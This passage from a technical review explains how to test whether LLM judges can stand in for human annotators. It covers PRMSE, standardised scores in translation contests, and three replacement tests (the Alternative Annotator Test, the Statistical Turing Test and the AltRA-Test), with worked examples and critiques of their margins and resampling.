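| The same after removing the annotator's error | 0.12 | 0.12 |
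| Share of variance in human ratings explained | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Machine's PRMSE | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One annotator's PRMSE | 0.33 | 0.83 |

The machine explains much more of the variance in the careful annotators' ratings, although its scores are the same. PRMSE stays at 0.80.

*Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) tested PRMSE on simulated data, where the true scores were known. The simulation had 10,000 answers, 25 scoring systems and 200 annotators in four groups. The average correlation between annotators in the same group ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. For one good system, the correlation with the average of two annotators was 0.69 in the noisiest group and 0.86 in the most reliable one. Its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the known value of 0.80.

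Measuring the drop from human–human agreement didn't solve the problem. The drop for the same system ranged from −0.05 to −0.30. A negative drop means the machine agreed with people more than they agreed with each other, and this lead was largest with the worst annotators. When Loukina and colleagues evaluated each system on a different pair of annotators, ranking by the drop put some nearly perfect systems below some mediocre ones, while ranking by PRMSE gave the correct order.

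Part of that lead comes from comparing the machine with an average of two people, but the problem remains when the machine and the annotators are each compared with a single annotator. If r is the correlation between two annotators and q is the machine's correlation with true scores, the machine's expected correlation with one annotator is q × √r, so the drop is r − q × √r. The good system's q of 0.91 gives it a lead of 0.18 over the noisiest annotators and 0.01 over the most reliable. The raw gap is therefore a fair way to compare a judge with these particular people, but a poor way to compare judges tested on different datasets.

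PRMSE has the opposite weakness, because it measures the machine's accuracy without comparing it with a person's. A human baseline requires calculating the annotators' PRMSE too. Under the same assumptions, one annotator's PRMSE is 2 − 1/r. In the table above, the machine is far better than a noisy annotator and slightly worse than a careful one. If annotators correlate with each other at less than 0.50, their individual PRMSE is negative, meaning that giving every answer the average score would produce smaller errors than using one annotator's scores.

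A program trained on human scores has an advantage here. Uto points out that minimising squared error on the average human rating amounts to learning to predict the true score. Such a program gives scores near the middle when its predictions are uncertain, which keeps its squared errors small. An LLM that follows a rubric without such training has no comparable adjustment.

Loukina and colleagues assume that annotators' errors are random, average zero and don't depend on the answer or its true score. They recommend having different annotators score different answers, so that no single person's severity biases the results. Rotating annotators this way suits PRMSE but not z-scores. They also recommend at least 1,000 answers with two ratings, or perhaps 500 if annotators correlate above 0.65. With 100 answers and low agreement, some PRMSE estimates came out near 1.6, although the true value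 cannot exceed 1. Most LLM-judge studies have too few items with two labels to use PRMSE safely.

### How testing organisations set limits now

ETS considers machine and human scores interchangeable for most purposes when the PRMSE is above 0.95. Below 0.70, it says, there is very limited evidence that the machine measures what the scoring rubric describes. Between these values, the required PRMSE depends on the stakes, the machine's share of the total score, and whether there is other evidence that the machine measures the right skills.

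Casabianca and colleagues tested what a low PRMSE would do to students. They took a picture-description question from an English proficiency test for schoolchildren, on which the machine had a PRMSE of 0.986, and degraded its scores in different ways. They then checked how many of 11,532 students would stay at the proficiency level they got with human scoring:

| Machine scores | PRMSE | Same level, full test | Same level, shortened test |
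|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.986 | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Random noise added | 0.464 | 96.8% | 90.0% |
| Average shifted | 0.661 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Scores spread too widely | 0.678 | 99.3% | 98.7% |

Two machines with nearly the same PRMSE, 0.661 and 0.678, had very different effects on the shortened test. Later steps in calculating the final scores can correct some scale errors but can't remove added noise. Casabianca and colleagues support 0.70 as a minimum PRMSE, but they studied only one question and say that shorter tests need a higher value.

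They and ETS also justify 0.70 by analogy with people, since 0.70 is a common minimum for the correlation between annotators. The analogy is loose, because annotators who correlate at 0.70 have a PRMSE of only 0.57 by the formula above, and a PRMSE of 0.70 requires a correlation of 0.77. A machine with a PRMSE of 0.95 would be more accurate than almost any individual essay rater, which is a much higher standard than being interchangeable with one.

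Weighted kappa is still the most common measure. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, on a state test that combines machine and human scoring, lists it along with exact agreement and the standardised mean difference. A 2026 article in the journal *Assessing Writing*, summarised in Measurement Inc.'s *Research & Expertise*, compared GPT-4o with human scorers on 1,768 essays by children in grades 3 and 4. It used weighted kappa and the rates of exact agreement and agreement within one point, each with a human–human benchmark.

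Tian and colleagues report weighted kappa and PRMSE for four LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, on questions from Massachusetts state tests. Agreement with people was substantial in mathematics and science but varied in English. They describe a weighted kappa of 0.70 as generally acceptable and 0.80 as the target for operational use, and they note that few studies report PRMSE. They also cite a PRMSE of −0.62 for LLMs that scored short answers without examples. That is worse than a constant guess, but an annotator who correlates at 0.38 with colleagues also does worse than a constant guess, so without a human baseline the result does not show that people would do better.

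### Standardising scores in translation contests

Machine translation researchers use the other kind of z-score, which standardises each annotator's raw scores. In 2013, Graham and colleagues proposed having people rate translations on a continuous scale, in practice from 0 to 100, and standardising the ratings this way.

The Conference on Machine Translation's annual evaluation campaign made direct assessment its main form of human evaluation in 2017. Each annotator rated only some of the translations, so a system could score badly just because its annotators were harsh.

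If one annotator gives three translations 90, 80 and 70, and another gives the same three 60, 40 and 20, standardisation turns both sets into 1.22, 0 and −1.22. This removes the difference in severity and the second annotator's wider use of the scale. The standardised scores still show which translations each annotator thought were better, and researchers can average them over systems.

This works if each annotator sees a similar mix of good and bad translations. If not, standardisation removes real differences in quality. In this example, two equally strict annotators each rate two systems and score them perfectly:

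| System | Annotator | Raw score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 90 | +1 |
| Q | 1 | 80 | −1 |
| R | 2 | 70 | +1 |
| S | 2 | 60 | −1 |

System R now ranks above system Q, although its translations are 10 points worse. Annotator 1 looked lenient only because they rated better systems. Less extreme imbalances also matter. In simulations based on the campaign's data, Rebecca Knowles found in 2021 that an unusually good or bad system could change how the other systems ranked.

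Standardisation can also magnify trivial differences. If an annotator finds nearly every translation excellent and scores them from 97 to 100, a difference of two points may become two standard deviations. The best protection is to give every annotator a balanced mix of systems, preferably including some translations that everyone rates. When annotators' work doesn't overlap, as in the table, no calculation can show whether annotator 1 was lenient or rated better systems.

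Standardising an automated judge's scores before comparing them with human scores removes the overall harshness that the standardised mean difference is meant to measure. It is therefore safe only if the judge is used just to rank systems and rates them all on the same items. ETS uses standardised scores more narrowly, to check whether the machine is harsher toward some groups of students. It standardises the human and machine scores over the whole sample, then compares their averages for each group. This removes the machine's overall harshness but leaves any extra harshness toward one group visible.

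In 2024, the translation campaign moved most languages to Error Span Annotation, in which people mark the errors in a translation before scoring it from 0 to 100. That year it ranked systems by their average raw scores instead of standardised scores. Marking errors first gives annotators a common basis for scoring, but one person may still deduct more than another for the same error, so the campaign has to spread each system's translations evenly over its annotators.

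## Tests of whether a judge can replace an annotator

Essay-scoring guidelines limit how far a program's agreement may fall below the human level, but a judge tested on a few items can stay within the limit by luck. Two procedures from 2025 guard against this by using a hypothesis test to decide whether a judge can replace an annotator. Both use a stated margin instead of the z-score's cutoff of 1.

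### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, start from a practical choice. A researcher with a partly labelled dataset can hand the rest to an LLM or recruit another person. Their test builds on the leave-one-out design:

1. Leave out one annotator, A. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who chose A's label and the share who chose the judge's label. For numerical scores, use the distance from the remaining annotators' scores instead.
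2. Count the items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as A does, and the items on which A matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count for both. Dividing by the number of items gives each side's advantage probability.
3. Test whether A's advantage probability exceeds the judge's by less than an allowance, epsilon, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is. The test is a paired t-test, or a Wilcoxon test with fewer than 30 items.
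4. Repeat for every annotator and correct the p-values for multiple testing. The recommended Benjamini–Yekutieli correction allows for tests that share data, as these do.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of annotators against whom the result is significant. If it is at least 0.5, the judge passes.

"Winning" against an annotator means only that the judge probably doesn't lose by more than epsilon. This makes the procedure a non-inferiority test.

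Suppose three people, A, B and C, and a judge have each labelled the same 100 answers "yes" or "no". The judge does better than A on an answer only when A disagrees with both B and C and the judge agrees with them. It does worse than A only when all three people agree and the judge disagrees. The judge and A tie on all other answers.

In this invented example, the three people agree on 70 answers, and the judge disagrees with them on 10 of those. On the remaining 30, A is outvoted 6 times, B 9 times and C 15 times. The judge agrees with the majority in 4, 7 and 13 of those cases, respectively.

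| Person left out | Judge better | Person better | Tied | p-value, epsilon = 0.10 | p-value, epsilon = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 86 | 0.14 | 0.009 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 83 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| C | 13 | 10 | 77 | 0.004 | below 0.001 |

A's advantage probability is 0.96 and the judge's is 0.90, a difference of 0.06. If an item counts as +1 when A does better, −1 when the judge does better and 0 for a tie, the standard deviation over the 100 items is 0.371. With an epsilon of 0.15,

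t = (0.06 − 0.15) / (0.371 / √100) = −2.4

which gives the p-value of 0.009.

The correction compares the smallest of the three p-values with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. The largest p-value within its limit counts as significant, and so do all smaller ones. With an epsilon of 0.15, the judge wins against all three people and passes. With 0.10, it wins only against C, so its winning rate is 0.33 and it fails.

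On average, the judge agrees with a person on 78% of these answers, and two people agree on 80%. Whether the judge passes with this two-point gap depends on epsilon and the number of items. With 300 answers in the same proportions, the judge would win against B and C at an epsilon of 0.10 and pass.

### Recommended settings

Calderon and colleagues recommend an epsilon of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled ones such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They ask for at least three annotators, because with two the judge would represent one other person rather than a group. They consider 50 to 100 items enough in most cases, though in their data an epsilon of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150.

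Judges are compared by their average advantage probability, which is the mean of a judge's advantage probabilities over all annotators. This is the probability that the judge is as good as or better than a randomly chosen annotator. The judge in the example gets 0.90, which is easy to misread because most of it comes from ties.

A judge exactly as good as the annotators would score 0.5 plus half the share of ties. In the example, 82% of comparisons are ties, so the break-even value is 0.91 and the judge is slightly below it. On a task with few ties, a score of 0.60 could put the judge clearly ahead of the annotators. The average advantage probability can rank judges on one dataset, but it shows whether a judge is better than a person only when compared with the annotators' own figure.

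### Six models on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. These 2024-era models are now outdated, so the results are useful mainly for understanding the test. Llama and Mistral couldn't process images, so the study left them out of two datasets. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Dataset and task | Annotators | Epsilon | Models that passed | Highest average advantage probability |
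|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX: relation between two words | 8 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 | 0.74 |
| LGBTeen: emotional support in replies to queer youth | 4 experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 | 0.77 |
| MT-Bench: better of two conversations | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 | 0.77 |
| Framing: how articles frame climate change | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 | 0.92 |
| CEBaB-A: sentiment about aspects of restaurants | 10 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 | 0.94 |
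| SummEval: quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 | 0.62 |
| 10K Prompts: quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 | 0.80 |
| CEBaB-S: star ratings of restaurants | 10 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 | 0.90 |
| Lesion: features of skin lesions | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 | 0.81 |
| KiloGram: free-text descriptions of shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 | 0.61 |

Models passed in 25 of the 56 combinations. The task mattered more than the model, and results also differed within tasks. On the skin images, every model passed on colour features but had trouble with shape. A single verdict for a dataset can hide such differences, so testing each criterion separately is safer.

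The prompt could also change the verdict. On SummEval, GPT-4o mini had an average winning rate of zero over repeated draws of three annotators and 100 items. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised it to 0.77. The verdict applies to a model with a particular prompt, so a researcher who rewrites the prompt needs to run the test again.

The SummEval results also revealed a flaw in the test, since Mistral had the highest average advantage probability even though its scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.12. The experts gave 89% of summaries a 5 for consistency with the source text, and Mistral did much the same. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answers 5 would pass on that criterion, because nearly every item would be a tie.

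The same flaw would be more serious in safety work. Suppose three annotators agree that 5 of 100 answers break a rule, and a judge answers "no violation" every time. It does worse than each annotator on 5 items and better on none. Even with an epsilon of 0.10, the p-value is 0.012 against each annotator, so the judge passes the test with a perfect winning rate while missing every violation.

As a remedy, Calderon and colleagues weight each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is. The 5 violations together would then count as much as the 95 other answers, and the judge would fail. The result would be less precise, because by their formula those 100 answers would carry about as much information as 19 equally weighted ones. A safety study therefore needs either many more items or a sample with extra violations.

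### How epsilon and the panel drive the verdict

Calderon and colleagues varied epsilon for four of the models. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when epsilon was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. Their recommended values lie between these extremes, where the choice of epsilon most affects the result. They accept any value that a researcher can justify by the cost of annotation, the seriousness of mistakes and the reliability of the annotators.

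Experts get the largest epsilon because they are expensive, but they may also agree closely with each other, and then an epsilon of 0.2 is very generous. If three experts give identical labels to 100 items, a judge could contradict all of them on 13 items and still pass. With balanced labels, this judge's kappa would be 0.74 against a human kappa of 1, a drop of 0.26, while essay-scoring guidelines allow a drop of only 0.10.

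Epsilon applies to a difference in shares of items. If most items are ties, few are left on which a judge can lose, so even a poor judge may not lose by 20 percentage points. With noisier annotators, epsilon is smaller relative to the differences between them, but the results vary more by chance, so more items are needed. A researcher could set epsilon by deciding how many clear mistakes in 100 items would be acceptable, regardless of the annotators' job titles.

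With three annotators, the winning rate can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so the judge has to win against two of them. With four, it still needs only two wins. The correction becomes stricter as annotators are added. Two wins out of three normally require the second-smallest p-value to be at most 0.018, while five wins out of ten require the fifth-smallest to be at most about 0.009.

Counting wins reduces the influence of one bad annotator. Calderon and colleagues give the example of an LLM that scores 70 on an exam where three people score 80, 80 and 20. The LLM beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people. Similarly, one dissenting annotator can greatly improve a judge's z-score but can give it only one win. But if two of the three annotators are weak, the judge can pass without coming close to the good one.

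Like many published confidence intervals, the p-values account only for uncertainty from the choice of items, so a winning rate of 0.67 applies only to these three annotators. The wins aren't independent evidence either. In the yes-or-no example, the judge loses to A, B and C on the same 10 answers.

Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, show how uncertain a verdict can be. They used LLM judges to grade solutions to German law exam cases and compared the judges with five reviewers, each of whom scored between 7 and 21 of the solutions in the comparison. On solutions by human authors, with an epsilon of 0.15, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed with winning rates of 0.60, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed with 0.40, a difference of one reviewer.

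GPT-5.4-mini's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 0.95, and Nagl and colleagues call the passes a promising direction, not an established result. They also compared this judge with the reviewers using the case author's grade as the reference and an epsilon of 0.20. Its winning rate was again 0.60 on human-written solutions, but 0 on LLM-written ones. The result on LLM-written solutions is more relevant to a benchmark of LLMs, though with only 15 such solutions the test had little power. *BenGER* calls 0.20 the stricter setting, but a larger epsilon makes passing easier.

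The test also works poorly when many annotators each rate only a few items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated 10 pairs of texts. The individual tests had too little power for the winning rate to be informative, so the study used the average advantage probability instead. This average gives a usable estimate of overall performance, but it drops the allowance and the protection against lucky results.

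### A 2026 study that used the test

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the internal activity of language models into regions and had GPT-5-mini describe what varied within each region. The judge decided whether each direction of variation reflected meaning or syntax. To check these decisions, three annotators, all graduate or doctoral students in language processing, labelled 58 of the directions.

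The students had an average kappa of 0.29 with each other, and the judge had an average kappa of 0.44 with them. With an epsilon of 0.1, the judge won against all three. The comparison is fair because both kappas use single annotators as the target. The judge's lead of 0.15 supports using it in place of another student, but doesn't show that the labels are accurate. The students' low kappa means they often disagreed about the labels, and Calderon and colleagues advise a smaller epsilon and more items when agreement is low.

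On an easier task, sorting 29 regions into broad and narrow, the annotators and the judge agreed on every label, so every kappa was 1 and the judge passed again. It passed only because epsilon was above zero. Every item was a tie, so an epsilon of zero would have left no difference to test. The raw result, 29 matching labels out of 29, is more informative than the winning rate.

A win at an epsilon of 0.1 shows only that a judge is not much worse than a person. It does not support Shafran and colleagues' description of the first judge as significantly outperforming the excluded students, or of the second as statistically indistinguishable from people. A researcher would have to set epsilon to zero to show that a judge is better than a person, and use a different test to show that the two are indistinguishable.

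### The Statistical Turing Test

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) propose an equivalence test. They call it a Statistical Turing Test because a judge passes if including it in a group of annotators barely changes how well the group agrees. A judge can therefore fail by agreeing with people too little or too much.

The procedure first calculates Krippendorff's alpha for a group of human annotators. It then replaces one annotator's labels with the judge's and recalculates alpha for this mixed panel, doing this for each annotator in turn. To measure uncertainty, it repeats these calculations on many bootstrap samples of the items, using the same sample for the human group and the mixed panels each time. It then compares the average alpha of the mixed panels with the average for the human group. Two one-sided t-tests check that the difference is above the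 negative margin and below the positive one, and both must be significant.

To set the margin, a separate group of people labels the same items. The margin is the gap between the two groups' alphas, multiplied by a fraction. The paper gives 0.5 and 0.8 as example fractions but doesn't recommend a value.

He, Leng and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on 100 items each from MovieLens, where people rated films from 1 to 5, and PolitiFact, where crowdworkers rated the truthfulness of political statements on three levels. As a control, they replaced annotators with random labels instead. The margins below are averages over ten runs, given with their standard deviations. Each run used 300 bootstrap samples.

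| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators in the human group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the judge substituted | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels substituted | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 ± 0.014 | 0.034 ± 0.030 |
| Larger of the judge's two p-values | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Larger of the random labels' two p-values | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The judge passed on MovieLens and failed on PolitiFact. The paper concludes that LLMs can more easily stand in for people when rating films than when checking facts. It also concludes that the judge lowered agreement on PolitiFact, but average alpha there rose slightly, from 0.098 to 0.100. Random labels (p = 0.092) came closer to passing on PolitiFact than the judge did (p = 0.155), so the test is probably not measuring how well either one checks facts.

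### A noisy margin and a diluted judge

The margin varies too much between runs to show whether the judge can replace an annotator. On PolitiFact, it averaged 0.034 over the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.030. The judge changed alpha by only 0.002 on average, so it probably failed the test because the margin was close to zero in some runs.

This is similar to the problem with a standard deviation from three annotators. If the two human groups happen to agree equally well, the margin is tiny and even an excellent judge fails. A poor judge can pass when one group happens to contain several careless people, because that widens the margin. Larger groups don't fix this, because the alphas of two groups from the same population move closer together as people and items are added. The margin then shrinks toward zero, even though the loss of agreement a researcher can tolerate stays the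 same.

A judge's effect on agreement is also harder to detect in a large group. Replacing one of three annotators affects two of the three pairs. If everyone labels equally many items, replacing one of 19 affects about 11% of the pairs, and one of 43 about 5%. Labels that agree with people only at chance level should therefore lower alpha by about 5% on PolitiFact, from 0.098 to 0.093. The measured value was 0.090, so the random labels lowered alpha about as much as they could in a group that size.

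He, Leng and colleagues derive the same pattern, with the change in alpha inversely proportional to the number of annotators. They recommend choosing a group size at which adding more people makes little difference. A group that large gives a stable result, but it also makes a bad judge harder to detect. A panel of three or four would be a more demanding test, or the researcher could divide the change in alpha by the share of pairs affected.

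### More resampling can produce a pass

The most serious problem is in the formula for the t-tests:

t = (difference ± margin) / (s × √(1/n1 + 1/n2))

Here s is the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of bootstrap alphas. The formula uses n1 and n2 for the sample sizes, but the explanation below it uses B1 and B2, and B is the paper's symbol for the number of bootstrap samples. As written, the standard error shrinks as the number of bootstrap samples grows, even if annotators label no more items.

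Suppose a judge changes alpha by 0.010, the margin is 0.015 and s is 0.05. The larger p-value depends on the number of bootstrap samples:

| Bootstrap samples | Standard error | Larger p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0100 | 0.31 |
| 300 | 0.0041 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.0022 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | below 0.001 |

The judge fails with 300 resamples and passes with 1,000. Extra resamples make the average of the resampled alphas more precise, but they add no information about the judge or the people. With enough resamples, the judge passes whenever the measured difference is smaller than the measured margin, so the test no longer protects against a lucky set of items.

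This explanation fits the MovieLens results, where the p-values tended to fall as the number of samples rose from 50 to 500. He, Leng and colleagues interpret the fall as greater stability. The PolitiFact p-values showed no consistent trend, which is also unsurprising because more resampling pushes the p-value toward 1 in any run where the margin is smaller than the difference.

The bootstrap can still supply a valid test. Each sample should contain as many items as the original dataset and give one difference between the mixed panels' average alpha and the human group's alpha. If the middle 90% of these differences lies inside a margin chosen in advance, the judge passes an equivalence test at the 5% level. Drawing more samples makes the ends of that interval more precise, but only adding items to the dataset would systematically narrow it.

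### When to use non-inferiority and when equivalence

Non-inferiority is the right standard for most uses of an automated judge. A developer who wants to know how often a model breaks a rule needs one good label per answer, so a judge that captures the annotators' shared judgment better than a typical annotator does is an improvement. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) make this argument for their own replacement test in *AltRA-Test*, noting that an equivalence test would reject such a judge.

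On PolitiFact, the judge's two p-values were 0.047 and 0.155. The 0.047 is for the check that the judge doesn't lower agreement too much, which can be inferred from the results for random labels, since those lower agreement. The judge failed the other check because the test couldn't rule out that it raised agreement by more than the margin. A non-inferiority test requires only the first check, so the judge would have narrowly passed one with the same data and margin.

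Equivalence is the better standard when the disagreement between people is of interest. A researcher studying how widely opinions differ on offensive jokes would be misled by a judge that always sides with the majority, because replacing annotators with it would make the group look more united. Similarly, if people label half of a dataset and a judge that agrees with people unusually well labels the other half, the judge's half will seem less controversial even if the items are similar.

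Passing an equivalence test on alpha is weak evidence that a judge preserves a range of opinions. On PolitiFact, the judge mostly avoided "true" and "false" and chose the middle label. People didn't do this, yet the average alpha hardly changed. A researcher who needs the full range of opinions should also compare how often the judge and the annotators use each label, and check the judge separately against each group whose views matter.

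## A replacement test checked against known answers

On DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations with safety labels, the Alternative Annotator Test accepted nine of 11 LLM judges and the Statistical Turing Test accepted two. Part of this difference is by design, because the Statistical Turing Test is an equivalence test and also rejects judges that agree with people unusually well. We can't tell how many of the nine should have passed without knowing whether each judge's labels are closer to the truth than the annotators' labels, and on most tasks human labels are the only evidence of the truth.

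*All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, which compares crowd and expert safety labels on 350 chatbot conversations, argues against simply treating the expert labels as ground truth. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 crowd raters label all 350 conversations, which safety experts also labeled. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the expert label was unsafe and the crowd's was safe. A judge that flags what the experts flag would therefore look excellent when compared with the experts but much too strict when compared with the crowd.

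In November 2026, Omar and colleagues used simulations to get around the problem. They created items with known labels, simulated annotators and judges with chosen error rates, and counted how often each test accepted judges that were better or worse than the annotators. They did this mainly to check their own AltRA-Test (short for "alternative annotator test with resampled annotations").

### How the AltRA-Test works

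The test has six steps:

1. Draw items at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original dataset.
2. For each drawn item, pick k of its human labels at random. The default is three.
3. Replace one of these labels, also chosen at random, with the judge's label. This gives a mixed panel alongside the human one.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both panels over the whole sample, and subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha.
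5. Add a margin, which is the loss of agreement that the researcher will tolerate.
6. Repeat several hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

This is a non-inferiority test. It avoids the resampling problem in the Statistical Turing Test's formula, because more repetitions only give a more precise estimate of the same percentage.

The margin depends on how much people disagree:

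margin = c × (3/k) × (1 − human alpha)

Omar and colleagues recommend a c of 0.1. With panels of three, this allows the mixed panel up to 10% more disagreement than the human panel. If human alpha is 0.8, disagreement is 0.2 and the margin is 0.02, so the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.78. If human alpha is 0.3, the margin is 0.07 and the limit is 0.23.

These limits are for a panel in which two of the three labels still come from people, so the judge itself can fall further behind. If the judge uses each label as often as people do, the paper's formula for the effect of panel size implies that replacing one label in three changes alpha by two thirds of the judge's own gap. The judge's alpha with people can therefore be lower than human alpha by one and a half times the margin:

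| Human alpha | Margin | Lowest alpha for the mixed panel | Lowest alpha between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.885 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.195 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.035 |

The last column is the same for any panel size, because the margin and the judge's effect on alpha both shrink in proportion to 1/k. When people agree well, the test is much stricter than the essay-scoring guideline, which allows a drop of almost 0.10. At a human alpha of 0.3, the two are about equally strict.

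Like a z-score cutoff, the margin is wider on tasks where people agree less. But the margin depends on the average level of disagreement, which a few hundred items are enough to measure fairly well, rather than on the standard deviation of three kappas.

### Judges of known quality

In the basic simulation, each item has one true label out of four, and six annotators label every item. An annotator with a noise level of 0.3 gives the true label 70% of the time and otherwise guesses, picking each label as often as it occurs overall. All the annotators share one noise level and the judge has its own. Each level takes one of five values from 0.1 to 0.5, which gives 25 combinations. The judge is better than the annotators in 10 of them, worse in 10 and equally good in five. Omar and colleagues ran each test 100 times per combination.

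With a c of 0.1, the AltRA-Test accepted 88% of better judges with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of worse judges at every sample size. With yes-or-no labels, it accepted only 82% of better judges at 200 items, because two raters often agree by chance when they have only two labels to choose from. Safety judges often give such labels, so 100 items will often be too few.

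Worse judges had a low pass rate partly because the datasets were small. In this simulation, the expected alpha between two raters is the product of the shares of items on which each doesn't guess. Annotators with a noise level of 0.4 should have an alpha of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other, and a judge with a noise level of 0.5 should have an alpha of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 with them. The margin allows any alpha above 0.264, so this worse judge is acceptable by the test's standard. It passed only 8% of the time with 200 items because that was too few to show that its alpha was above 0.264.

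By the same calculation, a judge with a noise level of 0.4 is just inside the margin when the annotators' level is 0.3. With enough items, the judge would pass almost every time in both combinations, and the overall pass rate for worse judges would approach 20%. A researcher with thousands of items should therefore use a smaller c, such as 0.06, which would exclude both judges.

### No record of who labelled what

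The two earlier tests require a record of which annotator gave which label, and the same annotators must label many items. The AltRA-Test uses only the set of labels on each item. Omar and colleagues say that 11 of their 20 real datasets don't meet the earlier tests' requirements, and seven of the 20 don't identify annotators. In the simulations, the pass rates were nearly the same whether each annotator labelled one item or all 200.

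The test doesn't estimate how much annotators vary. It compares the judge with a label drawn at random from the pool, so it can't show whether the judge's agreement would be unusual for a person, or whether one bad annotator has lowered the standard.

Suppose four careful annotators have a noise level of 0.1, a fifth guesses every time, and the judge has a noise level of 0.3. The expected alpha is 0.81 between two careful annotators and zero for any pair that includes the guesser, so the average over the ten pairs is 0.486. The judge's expected alpha is 0.63 with each careful annotator and zero with the guesser, which averages 0.504. Because its average is slightly higher than the annotators', the judge would pass with enough items, although it is clearly worse than four of the five. If the four labels are equally common, the judge is also less accurate (77.5%) than the average annotator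 (79%).

The Alternative Annotator Test would handle this case better. With an allowance of 0.10, the judge would fail because it would beat only the guesser. Researchers who know which annotator gave each label could also find the guesser and remove that person's labels before running either test.

Every simulated annotator has the same noise level. In one variation, each annotator favours certain labels when guessing, but all of them still guess equally often. The simulations therefore can't show what happens when some annotators are much more careful than others, which is common in crowdsourced data.

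Ignoring raters' identities can also make results look too certain. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between two models on the DICES-350 ratings. They randomly altered 30% of the second model's labels, so the first model should win. With 5,000 labels, the difference in accuracy had a p-value of 0.045 when they resampled raters, keeping each person's labels together. The p-value fell to 0.019 when they resampled labels within each conversation and ignored who gave them. With only 20% of the labels altered, resampling labels found a significant difference with 25,000 labels, while resampling raters found none even with 50,000.

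The AltRA-Test also draws labels within each item. Its two panels share most of their labels, which should cancel some of the error from the choice of raters, but neither paper measures how much. The test's mathematical guarantee assumes the items are drawn independently, so with a fixed panel it accounts only for error from the choice of items, as do the Alternative Annotator Test's p-values.

### The comparison with the earlier tests

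To compare the tests fairly, Omar and colleagues varied the strictness setting of each one. They also made a non-inferiority version of the Statistical Turing Test. Among settings that accepted fewer than 5% of worse judges, the AltRA-Test accepted more of the better judges than any other test did. Its lead was largest with few items and became small as items were added. Omar and colleagues suggest that the AltRA-Test does better because it pools all the labels instead of dividing them by annotator.

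The pass rates differed more when people had a weakness that the judge lacked. In this variation, each item has one tempting wrong label, and annotators choose it half the time when they err. With 200 items and one fixed setting for each test, the results were:

| Test | Worse judges accepted | Better judges accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AltRA-Test | 2% | 91% |
| Alternative Annotator Test | 18% | 90% |
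| Statistical Turing Test, non-inferiority version | 9% | 91% |

This is good evidence for the AltRA-Test when annotators are about equally reliable, but weaker evidence for preferring it in general, because the Alternative Annotator Test is more robust to one bad annotator.

Omar and colleagues also offer an equivalence version of the AltRA-Test, which needs far more data. With a c of 0.125, it accepted judges that were exactly as noisy as the annotators only 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. A researcher who needs a judge to reproduce the human level of disagreement should therefore plan for many more than 300 items.

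### When people barely agree

The margin grows as human agreement falls, so at some point even a useless judge can pass. Omar and colleagues tested this with a judge that labels at random:

| Human alpha | Random judge passed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Never |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 6% to 12% of runs |
| Below 0.05 | 62% to 92% of runs |

A judge that always gave the most common label passed less often, in at most 32% of runs and only when human alpha was near zero. The paper recommends using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

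The human alpha at which a random judge starts to pass also depends on the number of items. A judge that guesses each label at random, as often as people use it, has an expected alpha of zero with people. By the formula above, zero is within the margin whenever human alpha is below 0.15/1.15, or about 0.13. At a human alpha of 0.12, a random judge fails only because the dataset is too small to show that it meets the standard. With many thousands of items, it would pass.

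The floor of 0.2 rules out pure guessing at any sample size, but the standard just above it is still low. At a human alpha of 0.2, the margin allows a judge to pass with an alpha with people just above 0.08, less than half the human level. On such a task, the two alphas are more informative than the verdict.

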